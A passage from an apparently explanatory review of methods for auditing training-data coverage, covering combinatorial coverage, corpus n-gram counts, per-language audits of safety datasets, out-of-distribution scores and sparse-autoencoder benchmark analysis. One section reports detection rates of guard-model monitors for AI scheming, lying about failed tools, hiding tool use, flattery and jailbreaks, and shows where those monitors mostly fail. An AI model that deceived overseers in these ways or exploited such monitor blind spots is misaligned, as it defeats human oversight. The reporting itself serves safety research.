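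Some combinations are missing because they can't exist. An expert writes rules to exclude these, such as pregnant men, and the algorithm checks the rules as it builds each combination. For the criminal records, the researchers excluded people whose marital status was unknown and people under 20 who weren't single. The method then proposed five combinations to collect, including widowed Hispanic people between 20 and 40. The rule about people under 20 shows that this step can hide real gaps, because married teenagers are rare but do exist.

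The greedy method also treats all rows as equally easy to get. Shahbazi and colleagues describe methods that account for the cost of drawing from different sources. In the simplest case, with two groups and equal costs, the best strategy is to draw from the source with the highest share of the smaller group. None of these methods estimates how much each new row would improve the model. That requires learning curves, which plot performance against the amount of data.

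### Attributes measured on a scale

Patterns need attributes with a small number of separate values. For age, a developer could use "young" and "old", but then people aged 35 and 36 might fall into different groups. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, replace groups with distances. They rescale every attribute to run from 0 to 1, then define coverage for any possible input q:

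q is covered if at least k rows of the dataset lie within distance ρ of q

For two attributes, an algorithm computes the uncovered region exactly. It divides the space into cells so that every point in a cell has the same k nearest rows (a k-th order Voronoi diagram). A point is covered if all k of those rows are within ρ of it. With more attributes, the number of cells grows too quickly, so a second algorithm draws random points, checks whether each one is covered, and trains a classifier to predict coverage everywhere else. It doubles the number of points until the classifier's error is small enough. A decision tree then describes the uncovered region as readable ranges of values.

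Grouping values into bins was a poor substitute. The researchers took 900 points from a Danish road dataset and applied DeepDiver to grids of various sizes. DeepDiver labelled more than 58% of the uncovered test points as covered on every grid. Finer grids helped at first, but beyond six bins per attribute the error rose again, reaching 92%.

One of their experiments shows when an uncovered region matters. They sampled about 11,000 points from a picture of a cat, labelled each as cat or background, and removed all the points from a patch that contained an ear. A decision tree trained on the rest drew the cat's outline straight across the base of the ear. It missed 54% of the cat points in the patch, compared with less than 5% overall. When the researchers put the removed points back, its miss rate in the patch fell below 2%. They note that if the patch had been entirely inside the cat's body,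 the classifier could have done well without any data there. Nobody can tell from the remaining points alone whether a gap contains an ear.

The size of an uncovered region can also mislead. In a dataset of about half a million US flights, more than 98% of the space was uncovered, because most flights have very similar values. Yet all 200 randomly chosen test flights were covered. Nearly all of the uncovered space represented flights that hardly ever happen.

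### Comparing training data with use

Missing combinations matter in practice only if they occur in use. Software testers have a related method, combinatorial testing, which grew out of evidence that most software faults involve interactions among only two, three or four components. A t-way combination is a set of values for t attributes, the same as a pattern at level t. Combinatorial coverage is the share of all valid t-way combinations that appear in a dataset. The five conversations contain eight of the 12 possible two-way combinations, so their two-way coverage is 67%.

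When researchers first applied this idea to machine learning, critics objected that most of the possible combinations never occur naturally. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure that compares two datasets instead:

set difference = (t-way combinations in use but not in training) / (t-way combinations in use)

Suppose two new conversations arrive, 110 and 001. They contain six two-way combinations, of which 11X and 1X0 are missing from the training data. The set difference counts only combinations that appear in the new conversations, so it is 2/6, or 33%.

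The measure fits an otherwise puzzling result with satellite images. *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, by Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues, describes two collections, with 21,151 and 10,849 images, used to train models to detect whether an image contained an aircraft. A model trained on the larger collection lost accuracy on the smaller one, but a model trained on the smaller collection did just as well on the larger. The coverage figures are in a set of slides by Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*. The larger collection, from Southern California, contained 88% of the combinations in the smaller, northern one, which contained 98% of the combinations in the larger. These figures fit the direction of the drop, but they come from a single pair of datasets, and a measure with no predictive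 value would get the direction right half the time.

### Do the counts predict errors?

Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) ran a more detailed test in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a paper with the same title as the slides. They trained a classifier on upright handwritten digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each image with four attributes: the digit, whether it has a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map. They made the map with a small network that compresses each image into a few numbers, so that similar images end up close together. They then compared the two-way combinations of these attributes in the training and test sets, in both directions.

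| Rotation | Accuracy | Combinations in rotated images but not in upright ones | Combinations in upright images but not in rotated ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 15° | 95% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 9% | 28% |

The natural measure of a coverage gap is the share of combinations in use that are absent from training, but it stays between 5% and 10% while accuracy falls from 95% to 17%. Only the reverse measure, the share of training combinations that no longer appear in use, rises steadily as accuracy falls. Cody and colleagues treat this rise as evidence that coverage correlates with error. The reverse measure may help detect that the inputs have changed, but it doesn't identify what the training data lacks.

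Coverage did better at sorting individual images. At 45 degrees, the classifier correctly classified 49% of the images whose combinations had all appeared in training, and 18% of those with at least one missing combination. However, the first group was about five times as large, so a developer who reviewed only the images with missing combinations would have overlooked about three quarters of the errors.

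When Cody and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier only on images with missing combinations, its accuracy at 60, 75 and 90 degrees didn't improve. Mixing a random sample with images from the regions of the map where missing combinations occurred worked better, even if those images had no missing combinations. Missing combinations may therefore be more useful for choosing which regions to collect data from than for choosing the exact examples.

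Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, looked for the same relationship in six public datasets, on subjects from wine to breast cancer. They again measured the share of training combinations absent from the test items, first for correctly classified items and then for misclassified ones, and found a difference in nearly every case. But most classifiers made fewer mistakes than correct predictions, and a smaller set of items naturally contains fewer combinations, which could account for much of the difference.

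Their main proposal was to transform the attributes first, with a method that moves items from different classes further apart. This increased the difference in 10 of 18 comparisons but reduced it in all three comparisons on a dataset about rice. The transformation also used the class labels of all the data, including the test items, and a developer wouldn't have those labels for new inputs.

Studies from 2025 and 2026 differ on how much missing data matters. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, removed up to 100% of a disadvantaged group from the training data while keeping that group in the test data. They did this with seven datasets, including the criminal records that ProPublica published. Underrepresentation led to less discrimination than the literature had suggested. Biased labels, which the researchers simulated by changing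 some of the group's positive labels to negative, did more damage. One way to reconcile this with the experiment on Hispanic women is that leaving out a group does little harm when the model has other information that predicts outcomes equally well for everyone. Counting rows doesn't reveal whether the model has such information, and it would also miss wrong labels in a well-represented group.

Ahammed, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts*, found more support for counting. They counted how often each visual feature appears within each class of images, and found that image models represented the rarer class-feature pairs less well. Removing examples of a pair also made its representation worse, which suggests that the shortage was a cause. In one dataset of bird photographs, 53.9% of the species-feature pairs had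 no examples. Many of these are probably not gaps, though, because the species never has that feature, such as a red bill.

Even a large and obvious change in the inputs may not harm a model's performance. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) tests a tumour-classifying model on data from two sites outside its original setting. It measures overall differences in the images rather than counting combinations. Data from both sites differed greatly from the original data, but performance fell substantially at only one site.

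Coverage measures usually record only whether a combination is present, which may be another weakness. One occurrence may be enough to trigger a fault in ordinary software, but a model may need many examples. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore counted how often each combination appeared in a public dataset and varied how uneven those counts were. Greater imbalance sometimes reduced performance and sometimes improved it, and adding more data didn't always help. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) also defines measures based on frequency, for tasks that chain several operations. These measures compare training and test data by how often each operation appears in each position and how often each pair of operations appears side by side.

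### Choosing attributes and thresholds

The threshold is partly a convention. Asudeh and colleagues cite a recommended range of 20 to 50 rows per subgroup but use 10 for the criminal records. *Explanatory Debiasing* (2025) gives a medical example with a minimum of 200, so a group of 150 patients fails, though it would pass with a threshold of 30. Developers can base the threshold on evidence by measuring how performance changes as they add rows, but the right number may differ between groups.

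For continuous attributes, someone also has to choose the distance ρ. One method in the 2021 paper adjusts ρ until a chosen share of the space, such as 10%, is uncovered. This helps find the emptiest parts of a dataset. But any dataset would then have about 10% of its space uncovered, so the figure doesn't measure whether the dataset as a whole is adequate.

The choice of attributes matters even more. In the test with rotated digits, coverage had no correlation with error until Cody and colleagues added the map region, the only attribute that changed much with rotation. Slides by Lanus and colleagues describe an experiment on another set of aircraft images, in which the researchers left some attribute values out of training. Landscape type, hour of the day and image resolution had statistically significant effects on performance. Camera angle didn't, and the results for season were mixed.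 An auditor who treated all five alike would have spent some effort on gaps that made no measurable difference.

Counting also requires labels for the attributes, and many image collections have none for race or sex. Shahbazi and colleagues suggest showing people batches of images and asking whether a batch contains anyone from a given group. A "no" rules out the whole batch, so confirming that a group is absent from 10,000 photographs would take 200 questions with batches of 50, instead of 10,000 questions with single photographs. If the answer is "yes", the algorithm splits the batch and people check the smaller batches, until enough members have been found to meet the threshold. Text has a similar problem, because someone has to identify the language or topic of each document before counting.

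Counting can't reveal a gap in an attribute that isn't on the list. The audit found the gap at 1XX in the five conversations because tool use was one of the three listed attributes. If the auditor had listed only language and length, the same conversations would have covered all four combinations, and the audit would have found nothing missing.

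## Checking text datasets by wording, language and topic

A training conversation has a language, a topic, a tone and many other properties. Text doesn't come with these labelled, so an auditor has to label the whole dataset again for each one. Even a cheap labelling method becomes expensive across trillions of tokens. The training text of most commercial models is also private.

Checking a corpus by wording requires no labels, because a program can look up how often a phrase occurs. The search is fast once someone has built an index. A common choice is a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other in the list. To find them, the program looks at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. With 1.3 trillion positions, this takes about 40 steps.

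### Word sequences and wrong answers

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) built such an index for RedPajama, a public corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. They used it to test whether wording missing from the corpus predicts hallucination, meaning a wrong or unsupported answer. Two models trained on RedPajama answered questions from TriviaQA and NQ-Open, which ask for facts from memory, and from CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer. The researchers then counted how often the token sequences in each question and answer occurred in the corpus.

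Longer sequences were often missing. The table gives the share of sequences in the questions that never occur in RedPajama.

| Question set | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens | Five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.03% | 3.3% | 15.0% | 32.0% |
| NQ-Open | 0.06% | 4.8% | 21.1% | 44.4% |
| CoQA | 0.02% | 1.6% | 9.4% | 24.8% |

Many of the missing sequences are ordinary, such as "asked king to send him". A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^18 four-token sequences, and a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens can contain at most one in five million of them. Most of the rest are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible sequences than any corpus could hold.

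Taken alone, the counts were weak predictors. Zhang and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would have a higher count than a randomly chosen wrong one, so that 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the wording of the question, the result was about 0.6 on TriviaQA and NQ-Open, and there was no measurable relationship on CoQA. The probability that the model gave to its own answer was a better predictor on all three sets. (One count did fairly well: on CoQA, answers that were common in the corpus were more often correct, at least under strict marking.)

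The researchers also trained small classifiers to spot wrong answers, using equal numbers of right and wrong ones. On TriviaQA, a shallow decision tree was 77.3% accurate using only the model's probability for its answer, and 78.1% accurate with the counts added. A deeper tree's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 77.8%. These gains are no larger than the usual variation between runs. The second set of inputs also included the model's probability for the question, so the counts may not account for all of the gain.

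The gain on NQ-Open was much bigger, from 58.8% to 72.7% for the shallow tree, but adding the counts made the same kind of tree worse with the smaller model and a looser marking rule. Zhang and colleagues also trace some of the benefit to a formatting fault. One branch of a tree caught 57 wrong outputs, and in the examples they print, the model had written the label that introduces a question instead of an answer. Detecting this fault is useful, but the fault is unrelated to missing knowledge.

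The absence of a word sequence from the training data is poor evidence that a model will get something wrong, because models regularly answer questions whose exact wording they have never seen. The training data still matters, but the probability a model gives to an answer already depends on it, so counting word sequences adds less to a prediction of errors. A missing phrase also doesn't mean that the topic is missing. The phrase "macos operating system" was missing from RedPajama, but a web corpus of that size almost certainly contains a great deal about macOS.

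### Counting facts instead of phrases

The link is stronger when researchers count how often each fact appears in the pretraining data. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that this frequency strongly predicts whether the model can recall the fact, across languages.

*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses counts to decide when a model should look something up. The system extracts pairs of names from each sentence the model writes and checks whether they ever occur within 1,000 tokens of each other in a corpus of about 4 trillion tokens. If they never do, the system searches Wikipedia and the model rewrites the sentence. The system also searches before the model starts writing if the names in the question are rare. On questions that require combining several facts, the share of exactly correct answers was 5 to 12 points higher than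 with the best competing method. That gain includes the benefit of the search, so it isn't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' one or two points.

A count of zero can result from a false claim rather than a coverage gap. In one example, a model confidently named the wrong director. The check can expose this mistake because the wrong name never appears near the other name in the claim, but the corpus may well contain the correct name. An auditor who treated every zero as missing data could collect text that the corpus already has.

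Min and colleagues also tried the method on models whose training data is secret, using the public corpus as a substitute. Accuracy rose by up to 14 points, probably because large web corpora overlap so much. But a substitute for pretraining text reveals little about a private fine-tuning set, which is where Kutasov and colleagues reported the gap in Claude 4's safety training. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) explores another option, which is to estimate from a model's internal activity how often a term appeared in its training text.

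### Auditing one language at a time

People can check smaller datasets directly. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, audited 20 datasets that developers could use to train or test models on harmful content. They chose three languages: Hausa, which has few such resources; Swahili, which has more; and French, which has many. They examined 25 language slices, each consisting of one language within one dataset.

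For each slice they filled in a form with 31 fields, including how people produced the text, how many items there were and who checked the labels. They compared the descriptions in papers with the files that were actually available. They then rated six types of gap:

- **Provenance:** the text is translated or machine-generated, sometimes despite descriptions that suggest native speakers wrote it.
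- **Annotation:** nobody reported how often the people labelling that language agreed, or agreement was low.
- **Access:** the data is unreleased, unlicensed or available only on request.
- **Harm categories:** whole kinds of harmful content are missing.
- **Reuse:** several datasets contain the same underlying text.
- **Measured quality:** one language scores worse than another within the same study.

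Breaking the data down by both language and type of harm gives the clearest result. In the table, "native" means people originally wrote the text in that language, and "adapted" means native speakers adjusted a translation to their own culture.

| Harm category | Hausa | Swahili | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Native | Native | Native and translated |
| Harassment | Native | Native | Native and translated |
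| Self-harm | None | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Extremism | None | Native, in part | Translated only |
| Sexual content | Translated only | Adapted only | Native and translated |
| Misinformation | Translated or synthetic only | Native | Translated only |

Neither African language has any native text on self-harm or sexual content. Hausa has no text at all on self-harm, so that combination of language and topic is a maximal uncovered pattern if the threshold is one dataset. Onuoha and colleagues consider these the most urgent gaps because people often discuss both subjects through idiom and euphemism. A translated dataset contains what an English speaker might write, so a model could learn all of it and still miss the expressions that Hausa speakers use.

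French has more data overall but no native text on misinformation, whereas Swahili has some because researchers collected tweets about an election. Coverage therefore depends partly on what local researchers chose to study. Nearly all the native text in Hausa and Swahili comes from Twitter, and none of the Hausa is in Ajami, the Arabic-derived script that some Hausa writers use.

The audit has weaknesses. The researchers found datasets by following citations and running targeted searches, so they may have missed some. One person rated each slice and nobody independently repeated the ratings, a shortcoming they criticise in other people's datasets. They also say they dropped one Hausa dataset because its makers never released it, but it is still among the 25 slices.

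### What "covers 14 languages" leaves out

A developer who needs one particular language learns almost nothing from a claim about the whole dataset, such as "covers 14 languages." That claim would be true even if each language had a single example. In a dataset of 20,000 examples, the average would be about 1,430 per language, but one language might have only 300, all machine-translated and checked by one person.

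Even slice-level numbers can mislead if nobody checks the files. The paper on TukaBench, a safety test for African languages, describes 986 Hausa prompts, but Onuoha and colleagues found only 300 in the release. The audit has more slices for Swahili (ten) than for French (eight), partly because the same pool of tweets appears in four datasets with different labels. Tests drawn from two of those datasets are therefore not independent.

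Reports on label reliability are also incomplete. Only six of the 25 slices came with a score for agreement among that language's labellers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores ranged from 0.13 for Swahili to 0.75 for Hausa. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that the low Swahili score reflects categories that didn't suit the country, rather than careless labellers.

A claim can also be correct about the language but concern a different topic. A national AI safety institute helped test whether models using tools in Swahili would commit fraud or leak private information. A report that safety testing has been done in Swahili would be true, but those tests covered none of the six harm categories in the table.

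The word "native" causes similar confusion. TukaBench's prompts began in English and were machine-translated before native speakers edited them, although some descriptions imply that native speakers wrote them. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), published two months after the audit, has the same problem. It provides almost 2,000 prompts each in Hausa and Swahili, with a category for sexual content but no separate one for self-harm. A language model wrote the prompts in English, software translated them, and native speakers corrected the results. The charts nevertheless compare "native" African-language prompts with "English translations", which reverses the direction of translation.

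By the audit's definition, AfriGuard doesn't fill the native gap in sexual content. It may still help, because native speakers reviewed the situations behind the prompts for realism and cultural accuracy. Azime and colleagues also report those results by language. Reviewers rated the situations plausible about 98% of the time across the ten languages but 85% of the time for Wolof, a difference readers couldn't see from the average alone.

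*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, describes one in which translating text into English before checking it for toxicity worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages. But the review also concludes that translated tests often miss harms rooted in a particular culture.

### One pipeline, two languages

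The audit's best evidence on quality comes from a dataset that treated Hausa and Swahili the same way. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started from English questions by African experts such as doctors, teachers and lawyers. GPT-5 turned each question into a policy of five to eight rules for an AI assistant. Other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules, and Google Translate translated everything into African languages. An automatic scorer then rated the translations. The team set a pass mark of 70 after native speakers of four languages reviewed 20 examples each.

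Policies in Swahili averaged 93.3, but those in Hausa averaged 66.4, below the pass mark. Conversations scored well in both languages, with 97.0 in Swahili and 93.3 in Hausa. Since every step was the same, Onuoha and colleagues treat this as a controlled comparison, and they object that the Hausa slice was released anyway.

That objection is only partly fair. Abdullahi and colleagues removed test examples in which either the policy or the conversation scored too low. This cut the Hausa test set from 468 examples to 278 and left all 435 Swahili examples in place, so the published Hausa test examples did pass the filter. The training examples are more of a concern because the team scored only the test set, so the 1,656 Hausa training examples did not go through this filter.

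A shortage of Hausa text also seems unlikely to explain the low score. Policies in seven of the 11 languages averaged below 70, while Akan and Ewe scored about 95. Yet Azime and colleagues list 630 megabytes of Hausa in one large web corpus and only 25 megabytes of Twi, a variety of Akan. The scorer could be part of the problem, because it is a language model that may have missed mistakes in languages it had little training in, and no Akan or Ewe speaker checked its ratings.

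### From thin data to model behaviour

Lemofouet and colleagues found across the studies they reviewed that models generally have weaker safeguards in low-resource languages. Onuoha and colleagues argue that the scarcity of safety data in these languages is consistent with this pattern, but acknowledge that they can't show it is the cause. They examined only published datasets and don't know what commercial developers trained on. A company might have excellent private data in Hausa, or it might have used none of the datasets in the audit. Causation could also run the other way, if developers collected little data because nobody had yet shown them a problem.

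A third possibility is that both have a common cause. A model pretrained on little Hausa text will probably be worse at everything in Hausa, including recognising harmful requests, however good its safety data is. Azime and colleagues' results make this plausible. Responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, averaged 74 out of 100 for language quality in English and 8 in the African languages, as graded by another model. More safety examples in Hausa might do little for a model that can barely write the language, and a dataset audit can't establish whether a model lacks only those examples or also lacks basic ability in the language.

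## Looking for gaps inside the trained model

When a model's training data is private but its weights are public, as with Llama and Gemma, an auditor can run the model and record its activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes an input. If familiar and unfamiliar inputs produce different activations, those differences could help show what was missing from the training data.

### Confidence and distance

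An out-of-distribution score is a number that should separate inputs unlike the training data from the rest. The simplest one uses the model's confidence. For a classifier with K classes,

confidence(x) = the largest of p(1|x), p(2|x), …, p(K|x)

where p(c|x) is the probability that the model gives to class c. Low confidence counts as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

Distance scores use the activations instead. The usual choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

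distance(x) = the smallest, over all classes c, of (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c)

Here h(x) is the list of activations in the last layer before the output, μ_c is the average of that list over the training examples in class c, and Σ describes how widely the examples spread around their class averages. Σ⁻¹ makes a deviation count for more in directions where the examples hardly vary. In one dimension, if a class averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, an input at 16 has a squared distance of (6/2)², or 9. Another method measures the distance to the nearest individual examples, but according to *ReMaD* (2026), comparing each new input with stored examples takes a lot of computation for large datasets.

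Both distance methods need a sample of familiar inputs. If the training data is secret, the auditor has to supply a substitute, and the score then measures how far an input is from the substitute.

Confidence needs no such sample, but it can stay high for inputs far from the training data. The probabilities have to add up to 1 across the classes in training, and "something else" isn't one of them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat–dog classifier that receives a picture of an aeroplane. Suppose the classifier adds up its evidence for "cat" into a number z and converts it to a probability with 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A typical cat might have z = 3, which gives 95%. If the aeroplane has a lot of whatever separates cats from dogs, z could be 10, which gives a 99.995% probability of "cat". Confidence depends on how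 far an input is from the boundary between cats and dogs, and an aeroplane can be very far from it.

The problem is common. Li and colleagues tested 14 image models with thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images. With confidence-based scores, the models also accepted an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images. For a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, the figure was above 92% on two unfamiliar datasets. But one of those datasets has the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model's confidence there may often have been justified.

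Distance can fail for a different reason, which is that an unfamiliar input may produce activations close to those of a familiar one. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. The dogs' activations largely overlapped with the cats', because nothing in training had required the network to tell the two apart. The AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, was 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing. They also found that the directions that best reveal one kind of unfamiliar image do badly on others, so choosing the right directions requires examples of the kind being sought.

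### How the scores perform on language models

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own guard models, classifiers that flag unsafe conversations, so that they could be sure which inputs the training left out. They used about 85,000 labelled conversations and excluded seven kinds of misbehaviour. They then added Mahalanobis distance and perplexity scores to the guard model. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts a text. They set the threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

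The table gives the share of unsafe conversations that the monitors caught, for guard models based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Unsafe conversations | Guard model alone | With perplexity and distance |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 90.8% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get round safeguards) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
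| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

Feng and colleagues report that the average rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but both figures include the first row, which isn't out-of-distribution. Over the seven new kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The scores were almost no help with conversations that involved tools, where Kutasov and colleagues found the gap in Claude 4's safety training. This is partly because perplexity averages over all the tokens. If 294 tokens in a conversation have a surprise of 2 bits each and six have 10 bits each, the average is only 2.16 bits. A lie about a failed tool call may take up just a few tokens. The distance score relies on activations, which can lose distinctions that the guard model didn't need in training.

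A test in Swahili gave more encouraging results for finding coverage gaps. Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations, and the guard model flagged none of them. With the distance score added, it flagged 98.4%. These are false alarms for a monitor, but an auditor would call them correct, since the score had detected a language missing from the training conversations. The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance score's reference data, and the share flagged fell to 7.6%. The guard model itself had not changed, so a handful of examples can stop most of the alarms without teaching it anything about unsafe conversations in Swahili.

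Apparent successes can also have dull explanations. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested several scores on small language models. One had an AUROC of 0.919 at telling spam from ordinary text messages, but only 0.530 once the two groups had similar lengths. (Matching the lengths discards many messages, so the change of sample may account for some of the drop.)

On hate speech, a distance score ranked the groups backwards, with an AUROC of 0.444. A classifier trained with labels on the same activation features reached 0.644, so the features contained useful information that the distance score misused. Saghir traces the reversal to the spread of the two groups. Suppose that, in one dimension, ordinary texts centre on 0 with a variance of 9, and hateful texts centre on 2 with a variance of 1. The mean squared distance from 0 is 9 for ordinary texts and 2² + 1 = 5 for hateful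 ones. Hateful texts are closer to 0 on average, even though their centre is farther away, because they vary less. The reversal didn't occur on every task, and an auditor with no labelled examples couldn't tell whether the ranking was reversed.

In both studies, "unfamiliar" means unlike a chosen reference set. Pretraining data does contain hate speech, and Saghir says the scores don't measure whether something is missing from that data.

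An auditor may care more about finding wrong answers than unfamiliar inputs, and a model's confidence helps with that. In Zhang and colleagues' study of word sequences, confidence predicted errors better than counts of the training text did. But it becomes less reliable as inputs change. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests a language model that picks out names in text. The probability of the model's output separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.839 on the familiar kind of text, but only 0.661 on news and 0.626 on tweets. Repeating the question and measuring how often the answers agree doesn't solve the problem, because the model can give the same wrong answer each time.

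Idioms and metaphors are harder still. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, asked models whether expressions were literal or figurative. For several of the larger models, simple averages of the input's probability detected no errors on the hardest datasets. Adding finer measures, such as the most surprising token in the sentence, improved detection. But the researchers had to train the detector on examples of each model's mistakes, which an auditor still looking for a gap wouldn't have.

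### Sparse autoencoders

All of these scores reduce an input to a single number, so they can't show what is unfamiliar about it. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's activations into many features, most of which can be labeled. The method relies on the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a direction in its activations, and that these directions overlap so the model can represent more concepts than it has dimensions.

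The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a list of activations x from a few features:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Each d is a feature's direction and each z is how active that feature is, with zero meaning inactive. In the standard version, described by Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, training minimises the average of

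‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises feature activity, so the autoencoder learns to use only a few features at a time. Afterwards, a language model reads the passages that most activated a feature and writes a short label for it.

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies some features that are active almost exclusively on names a model knows, and others that are active on names it doesn't know. Strengthening a "known" feature during a question about a made-up athlete made the model more likely to invent an answer.

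### The Competency Gaps method

*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, by Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, uses these features to look for concepts that benchmarks don't test and concepts on which a model does badly. The method, called Competency Gaps, treats each feature as a concept and has three steps.

1. For every item in a benchmark, add up a concept's activation over all the tokens and divide by the number of tokens. If the activations on a four-token question are 0, 3, 5 and 0, the activation score is 2. The division keeps long items from dominating.
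2. Add up the concept's scores over the whole benchmark and divide by the average total for all concepts. This is the coverage ratio, and 1 means average coverage.
3. Calculate the model's accuracy with each item weighted by the concept's activation score:

accuracy on c = Σ (mark on item × score of c on item) / Σ (score of c on item)

Here is an invented benchmark with three questions and two concepts.

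| Question | Arithmetic score | Refusal score | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 2 | 2 out of 3 |

The average total is 4, so coverage is 6/4 = 1.5 for arithmetic and 2/4 = 0.5 for refusal. Accuracy is (2 + 3 + 0)/6, or 83%, for arithmetic and (0 + 0.5 + 0)/2, or 25%, for refusal. The ordinary benchmark score, 67%, would not show this difference.

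The method averages each concept's coverage across a set of benchmarks, counting coverage as zero wherever the concept is inactive. It classifies a concept as missing if this average is below a tiny cut-off.

### What the benchmarks left out

Bohacek and colleagues applied the method to five small open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama 8B trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The ten main benchmarks cover factual accuracy (Vectara and Natural Questions), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), reasoning (AGI Eval, LogicBench, Social IQA and WinoGrande) and social bias (BBQ and CROWS Pairs).

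In the main analysis, which used Llama, a few concepts had high coverage, including English football and the start of a new conversation, but most had very little. Of the 45,000 concepts, 314 were missing, or about 0.7%, which the paper rounds to 1%. Many of the missing and least covered concepts concern the assistant's conduct, such as asking for more information, explaining its limits or keeping professional boundaries in role-play. Others concern law and regulation.

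Some of these results may reflect the method more than the benchmarks. The activation score uses the text of the questions, and a question about arithmetic is unlikely to activate a feature for "the assistant explaining its limits". Uneven coverage is also normal, because some features are active far more often than others in any text. Bohacek and colleagues ran the same analysis on Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people compared chatbots, this time including the responses. Discussion of factual accuracy was among the least covered concepts there too. If people rarely raise a subject, its absence from a benchmark may not be much of a gap.

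The best evidence for the method comes from checks that don't depend on the autoencoder. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, two combinations of Qwen's features had almost no coverage: historical events with the Middle East, and Cuba with military conflict. A keyword search and a manual review confirmed that the benchmark had no questions on the Arab Spring or the Cuban Missile Crisis. Compilation and computer security had very low coverage in SWE-Bench, a test of software repair, and none of its 12 source projects is a compiler or a security tool. A person still has to recognise which empty combinations are important, since a dictionary of 160,000 features has more than 12 billion pairs.

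The scores changed little when Bohacek and colleagues repeated the analysis 100 times, leaving out a random fifth of the items each time. They also found similar themes when they used Gemma's activations and autoencoder to analyse Llama's marks. The method can therefore be used on models whose weights are secret, as long as someone can mark their answers. But the features then describe how Gemma represents the questions, so the analysis reveals nothing about the inside of the model being tested.

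### Agreement with AutoDetect

To check the weak spots, Bohacek and colleagues compared their results with those of AutoDetect, a tool in which language models write and mark test questions. AutoDetect had found weaknesses in 43 of its 116 categories. Competency Gaps recovered all 43 for Gemma and 42 for Llama, and flagged 73 more for each model.

The recovery rate is less impressive than it sounds because the method flagged almost every category. For Gemma, it flagged all 116 categories (43 + 73), so it could not have missed a weakness. For Llama, it flagged 115, and the one it left out was one AutoDetect *had* identified as weak. A rule that flagged everything would have matched AutoDetect at least as well. A comparison with garak, a toolkit for testing model security, has the same problem for Gemma, where the method flagged all 11 categories and garak had found nine of them to be weak.

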